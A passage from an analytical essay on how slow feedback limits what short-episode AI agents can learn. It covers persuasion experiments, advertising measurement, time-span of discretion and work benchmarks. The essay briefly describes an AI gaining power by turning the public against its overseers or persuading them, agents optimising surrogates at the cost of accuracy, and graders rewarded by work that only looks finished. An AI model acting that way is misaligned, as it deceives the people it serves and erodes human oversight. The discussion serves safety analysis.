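| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 16.8 | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | About 10 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates | About 2 to 4 | 1 month | About a third |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Warmth towards Republicans | 9.75 | 1 week | About a third |
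| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 12.9 | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Multiplying the early effects in the table by a standard factor would not have predicted the late ones. About a third of the effect on support for a candidate remained after one month, while almost all of the effect on conspiracy beliefs remained after two. The studies differ in subject, country and model, so the table can't show how fast changes in opinion fade in general.

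This variation would matter little if every message on a subject kept the same share of its effect, because the message with the largest immediate effect would still be the best. The ranking did hold in the 2026 comparison, where the AI was more persuasive than the humans both straight after the conversation and months later. But suppose one message moves opinion by 12 points and keeps a tenth of its effect until election day, while another moves it by 6 points and keeps half. An agent rewarded for immediate opinion change would learn to send the first message, even though its effect on election day would be 1.2 points and the second's would be 3.

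### Changing opinions and changing behavior

Even a lasting opinion is a surrogate for the action a campaign wants. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested how good a surrogate it is in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

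Models and prompting methods with larger effects on people's support for a petition did not have larger effects on whether people signed it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The strategy that changed opinions most in the second experiment was the least effective at getting signatures. With so few combinations, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but the result is still a clear reason not to train an agent on opinions when the goal is action.

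One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An opinion survey would therefore miss much of what a campaign gains by getting its supporters to act.

Effects on behavior can also fade. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. When the researchers gave participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

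Some campaigns aim only for an immediate action. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book using either a search engine or an AI agent that promoted certain titles. Of those who used the AI agent, 61.2% chose a promoted book, compared with 22.4% of those who used ordinary search. Because the choice was made within the conversation, an agent could learn from it in a short episode. The experiment did not test whether customers would keep using a shop that steered them like this, which would take longer to measure.

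### Eighteen million shoppers

A gap as large as the one in the book experiment would show up in a test with about 22 people in each group. Ordinary advertising is much harder to measure because its effects are much smaller and the behavior it tries to change is much noisier. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 field experiments with American retailers and financial companies, most of which reached millions of people. For the median experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the return on the advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company that appeared to break even might have lost half of what it spent or made a 50% profit.

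A typical retailer in their study looks roughly like this. During a campaign, customers spend an average of $7 each, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars. The advertising costs 14 cents per person, and half of any extra sales is profit. If the advertising raises sales by 35 cents per person, it earns 17.5 cents on a cost of 14, a return of 25%. With the same standards of evidence as in the earlier comparison of two options, the number of people needed in each group to detect any effect on sales is

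n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 75² / 0.35² = 720,000

Even this would only show that the advertising had some effect. The company would break even with 28 extra cents of sales per person, so it has to detect a difference of 7 cents to tell a 25% return from none. That is a fifth of the original effect, so the test needs 25 times as many people, or 18 million in each group.

Waiting longer can make the effect of advertising harder to measure. If the advertising affects only the first week's purchases, but the company counts ten weeks of sales to be safe, the later weeks add noise and no effect. If sales vary independently and by a similar amount each week, the company would need ten times as many people to measure the effect as precisely as it could from the first week alone. This gives advertisers a strong reason to use clicks and other surrogates, despite their faults.

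Election studies also need very large samples to detect small effects. A researcher who knew only how people voted would need about 2.5 million people in each group to detect contact that persuades one voter in 800. Surveying people before and after the contact reduces this number by accounting for differences that existed beforehand, but the researcher is then again measuring what people say rather than how they vote.

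### Training on one conversation at a time

A ten-minute conversation fits within an episode, and developers can already train a model on its immediate effect. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a conversation would change someone's opinion, and used its predictions to choose the AI's replies. This raised the persuasive effect of two open models by an average of 2.3 points. It also lowered the share of their claims that were accurate, which the reward did not measure, by 2.2 points.

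A campaign involves decisions that can't be rewarded on the basis of a single conversation. Suppose a group wants a city to build a tram line. In the first month, its organiser meets a shopkeepers' association, which agrees to stay neutral if the route changes. The agreement changes no voter's opinion that day, and the new route may even annoy some supporters. A year later, the association's neutrality could decide the vote. The organiser also has to choose when to spend the advertising budget, since support won too early may fade. An agent rewarded for daily poll results would skip the meeting and spend the money at once.

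Early work can also help a campaign later through what the campaign learns. The organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman ran experiments early in the 2016 election to find out which voters responded to its visits, then concentrated on those voters. In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimate that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. In their longer paper, they are more cautious and say such exceptions could be statistical flukes. If the gain was real, an agent rewarded only for opinions changed during the early visits would have had no reason to run the experiments well.

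An overseer could approve the meeting and the experiments in advance, as in MONA. But the overseer would need to forecast how each step affects a vote months later. Past campaigns provide little help because each election result reflects hundreds of decisions on both sides, as well as the economy and the news.

Kalla and Broockman suggest randomly assigning whole campaign strategies to different districts. Suppose a party's vote share, after adjusting for earlier results, has a standard deviation of 5 points across districts, and a better strategy adds 1 point. The party would need nearly 400 districts per strategy to detect the difference reliably. American state legislatures have more than 7,000 seats, so a national party could run such a test, but only about once every two years.

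Nobody has yet shown how much the effects of single conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some data for studying this, from 770 Italian adults who talked with AI in four rounds. Participants in such studies have also agreed to take part, usually for pay, whereas a real campaign has to get people's attention, often while opponents try to persuade them too.

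### A limit that may be worth keeping

A short-episode agent's weakness is only a drawback for most slow work, but it may also be a benefit in persuasion. An AI that is good at changing what a population believes over several years could use the same skill to gain power, by cultivating allies and gradually weakening support for the people who oversee it. An agent that gains nothing from changing next month's opinions has no incentive to do this, and its training gives it no practice at running such a campaign from start to finish.

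This protection is only partial because the agent can also persuade the overseer who approves its plans, just as BoMAI could persuade its operator. The overseer gives approval before any change of opinion has had time to fade. Training an agent to maximise immediate opinion change would make this problem worse, even if every episode were short.

People can also do the long-term planning themselves. A campaign manager could decide whom to approach and when, and use a short-episode agent for each conversation. The agent would not be trying to influence the election, but the manager would still get most of the benefit of its skill. Short episodes are therefore better at preventing an AI from running a campaign for its own ends than at preventing a person from using AI to run one.

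## How much paid work has slow feedback

A campaign manager who decides whom to approach and leaves each conversation to a short-episode agent is dividing the work by how soon it can be judged. Many other jobs might be divided the same way. The number depends on how much paid work can be judged only after a long delay, which official statistics on hours, wages and occupations don't record. The closest existing measure came out of arguments about pay at a British metalworking firm in the 1950s.

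### Jaques's time-span of discretion

Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst who advised the Glacier Metal Company, wanted a fair way to compare different jobs. He used the time-span of discretion, the longest time a person could go on using slightly poor judgement before a manager could be sure of it. To measure it, an interviewer asks the manager how long it would take, for each task in the job, to find out that the work had been a little too slow or too careless, and takes the longest answer. The time-span is a few hours for a typist whose boss reads every letter the same afternoon, and 18 months for an engineer whose new bearing isn't tested until then.

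Jaques claimed that a job's time-span accounts for both its pay and its rank. He asked people what their job ought to pay, and found that those in the same company with the same time-span tended to name similar amounts, which he called "felt-fair pay". *its about time underachievers* (2008), a blog post by a supporter, adds that the amount rises roughly exponentially from one level of management to the next, but varies a lot within each level. Jaques also argued that an organisation needs a new level of management where time-spans pass about three months, one year, two years, five years and so on.

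Some academics objected that the theory lacked quantitative evidence. Richardson, in *Fair Pay and Work*, responded with an experiment at Honeywell that found a direct relationship between time-span and felt-fair pay. Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, studied 152 public employees. The level of their work predicted their actual pay, and their opinions of fair pay were stable over three months.

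This is weaker support than it may seem, because pay and time-span both rise with seniority and would correlate even if time-span had no influence on pay. The manager who estimates the time-span also usually knows the job's rank, which may affect the estimate. Outside a single company, jobs with shorter time-spans can easily pay more. A football club's striker gets feedback on scoring every week but earns far more than a forester whose trees take forty years to mature.

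Time-span is also an imperfect measure of feedback delay. It ends when the manager reviews the work, which may be long before the outcome is known. If a manager reads each contract within a week, the lawyer who drafts them has a time-span of about a week, even though a bad clause might not reach a court for eight years. It also reflects only the longest task in a job. A sales director with one five-year plan and hundreds of routine decisions has a time-span of five years but gets quick feedback on most of the week's work.

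Still, it suggests that slow judgement takes up a small share of working time. In the technical departments of four academic libraries, for example, 37 posts had time-spans between two weeks and 18 months. Suppose a company has five levels, every manager has five direct reports, and pay doubles at each level. Jaques would expect 31 of its 781 people, those in the top three levels, to have time-spans of more than a year. They are 4% of the staff and receive 15% of the pay. With eight direct reports per manager, their share of the pay falls to about 6%. But pay is a poor measure of how much their decisions matter, because a bad choice of product can waste the work of everyone below them.

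### What benchmarks of paid work grade

Several benchmarks now test AI on the kind of work people pay for. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager prepares a price quotation for medical equipment.

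For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February.

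*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 longer projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The projects include animations, floor plans and web games. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

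At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, while Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1% for the same July update. Success rates did not fall as projects got longer. METR bases its time horizons on the assumption that they would, so this is further evidence that length and difficulty are separate properties.

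Newer tests are designed to be closer to a real job. Mercor's APEX-Agents gives agents a cluttered set of files and tasks in banking, consulting or corporate law. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks from their own workplace, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects.

| Benchmark | Work | Standard | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
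| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Evaluators decide whether a client would accept it | About 16% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | An AI checks the result against a list of requirements | 75.5% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's own work | The standards Epoch sets for its staff | 65% (October 2026) |

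The APEX-Agents figure comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* and may not be comparable with February's best score of 30%, because Mercor has since revised the tasks. The Epoch figure is an average over a list of requirements, so it doesn't mean the models finished 65% of the jobs. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

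For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose eleven fields in which they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and trading. The best model scored 12% in early November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month.

### Work that nobody can judge on delivery

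These scores arrive quickly because the benchmarks include only work that someone can assess quickly. Mazeika and colleagues explicitly required that evaluators be able to judge the work "on the spot", which ruled out search engine optimisation (getting a website to appear higher in search results) because its effects take time to show. They also ruled out open-ended jobs and work that depends on a team or on conversations with the client. Together, these rules excluded digital marketing, brand strategy, recruitment and project management. An agent could therefore pass every project in the index without showing that it can do any of these kinds of work.

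The GDPval tasks cover more occupations, but the graders still look only at the finished document. Brand and Burnham mention a task that asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period were still to come. A grader can compare two reports for clarity, sources and reasoning, but the grade does not depend on which one gave better advice to someone buying energy that spring. Newer models may also already know what happened, which is the same leak that backtests have.

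Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate of how much time AI saves has a similar gap. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of comparisons. If the professional redoes every task on which GPT-5 falls short, the work goes faster by a factor of

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12

If every attempt passed, the factor would be about 3.6. But this counts a document as finished once it passes review, so a budget mistake discovered at the end of the year adds nothing to the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very large in some fields.

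Reviewers can miss faults even in work that they could in principle judge at once. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Reviewers have to open the model to catch this. When the Center for AI Safety tried to automate the grading, its AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but using it as a source of reward would have encouraged deliverables that only look finished.

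High ratings at delivery may therefore overstate how well AI does at work with slow feedback. In the experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, AI research ideas scored higher than human ones before researchers carried them out, but lost that lead afterwards. Nobody has run a comparable test on a large sample of business plans or marketing campaigns, so the size and even the direction of the error in other fields are unknown.

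### Bounded services and agents trained on results

If so much work ends in a document that someone can check, the economy may not need agents with long-term goals. The engineer Eric Drexler made this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that a large collection of AI services could provide most of the value people expect from a general agent. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or criticising a plan. For a long-range decision, some services could propose competing plans, others could look for faults in them, and people would choose.

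Drexler included AI research itself. Researchers already divide it into tasks such as proposing a design, training a model and testing the result, and AI services could take over these tasks one at a time. AI would then speed up AI development without any system having the goal of improving itself.

The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, which makes it slower and more expensive than a system that acts by itself. In trading, that delay alone could make it fail. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent, because an agent can learn from the results of its actions which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the effort. Companies that used such agents would then outcompete companies that relied on people to carry out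 a system's advice.

Recent AI research gives some support to both Drexler and Gwern. The agents that beat safety researchers at fixing faults in small models worked in short runs on goals that people had set, much as Drexler proposed. But they succeeded by learning from the scores of their own attempts, which is Gwern's point.

The dispute matters less at the two extremes of delay. When results arrive within minutes, an agent can learn from them inside a short episode. When they take ten years, even an agent trained on real results has almost none to learn from. Gwern's argument is strongest in between, where results take months but arrive in large numbers. Suppose a company teaches a million pupils who all take an exam at the end of the year. Detecting a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 52% takes about 19,600 pupils, so the company could test around 50 changes to its teaching every year.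 A tutor rewarded only for today's lesson would learn nothing from those exams, and might favour lessons that pupils enjoy over lessons they remember.

The tutor's designer could train a forecaster on exam results and reward each lesson according to its forecast. But if the forecaster keeps learning from the tutor's own pupils, the incentivized episode extends to the exam. Keeping the episode short would require training the forecaster on pupils taught by somebody else. The forecaster would then be least reliable for teaching methods that nobody else had used.

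In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. The benchmark scores only partly fit the idea of a growing chasm, since scores on open-ended work have also risen quickly. But open-ended work can still have quick feedback. An illustration has no single right answer, yet a client can accept or reject it the same day. Open-ended work with slow feedback is a narrower category, and the benchmarks leave most of it out.

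### Work for AIs with short-term goals

Carlsmith thinks that AIs with only short-term goals could do a lot of the research needed to make AI safe. His examples include writing papers under supervision, running fairly short experiments, finding faults in code and attacking a system to test its security. He also expects the critical period for this research to be worryingly short, which would leave little time for projects that take ten years to produce results.

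Some people object that making AI safe will require at least one very large, long-term project that humans can't manage on their own, and therefore a powerful AI with long-term goals. Carlsmith gives this some weight but thinks they are too quick to infer that such a project needs such an AI. As in his example of the billion dollars, people may be able to recognise a good next step that they couldn't have thought of.

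Carlsmith concedes that the necessary steps might be too hard even to check, and that developers might not be able to control which goals an AI ends up with. A powerful short-term planner might also be fairly easy to turn into a dangerous long-term one. Because of competition, and because people want things like the highest possible profit over the next year, he thinks they may well train AIs with long-term goals even where short-term ones would do.

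Quick jobs can have late effects too. A chatbot that explains how to build a bomb has done harm even if nobody sets the bomb off for ten years. Developers use short conversations to train models to refuse such requests, and the reward includes a person's judgement of the distant consequences. Carlsmith suggests that people could often prevent late side effects in this way, by thinking through an AI's proposals themselves. There are usually more ways to avoid a disaster than to achieve one particular success, so a rough forecast may be enough.

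### Which decisions a person could keep

The table below is a judgement based on the cases so far, not a measurement. The delays are order-of-magnitude estimates, and every occupation includes some tasks with much shorter or longer delays.

| Work | When results show its quality | Does it split into checkable pieces? | Parts for episodic agents | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Minutes to days | Easily | Nearly all of it | How much risk of error to accept |
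| Software repair | Minutes for a test, months for ease of maintenance | Easily, with good tests | Finding and fixing faults | When to replace the whole system |
| Teaching | Days for a quiz, years for a career | Lessons do, motivation doesn't | Explaining, setting exercises, marking | What a pupil should study |
| Drug discovery | Days for a laboratory test, often years for a patient's survival | The chemistry does, the choice of target doesn't | Designing molecules, planning tests | Which cause of a disease to attack |
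| Venture investment | About ten years | The work does, the outcome doesn't | Reading accounts, researching markets | Which companies to back |
| Corporate strategy | Three to ten years | With difficulty | Testing prices, criticising plans | What business to be in |
| Diplomacy | Years or decades, sometimes never | Poorly | Translating, drafting, checking compliance | What to concede and whom to trust |

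Software repair ranks near the top because tests give quick feedback, but the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed every check and will still be hard to maintain. Diplomacy ranks last because there are few comparable cases, and if a treaty prevents a war, nobody sees the war that would have happened. A negotiator's concession may make sense only as part of a relationship that took years to build, so a colleague who reads just that day's notes could easily mark it as a mistake.

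A person can most easily keep control of long-term decisions when there are few of them. A venture fund that makes three investments a year can spend weeks on each, but no shopkeeper could approve thousands of price changes a day. Fortunately, price changes also give an agent quick feedback.

The arrangement works less well if the agents decide what the person gets to see. Suppose agents read applications from 300 start-ups and pass ten to the fund's partners, who invest in three. The agents have then made 290 of the 297 rejections. If they are rewarded according to the partners' opinion of the ten, they will learn to leave out the odd-looking company that the partners would have disliked at first but backed after a long conversation. The partners could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the rejected applications each year and recording what became of those companies.
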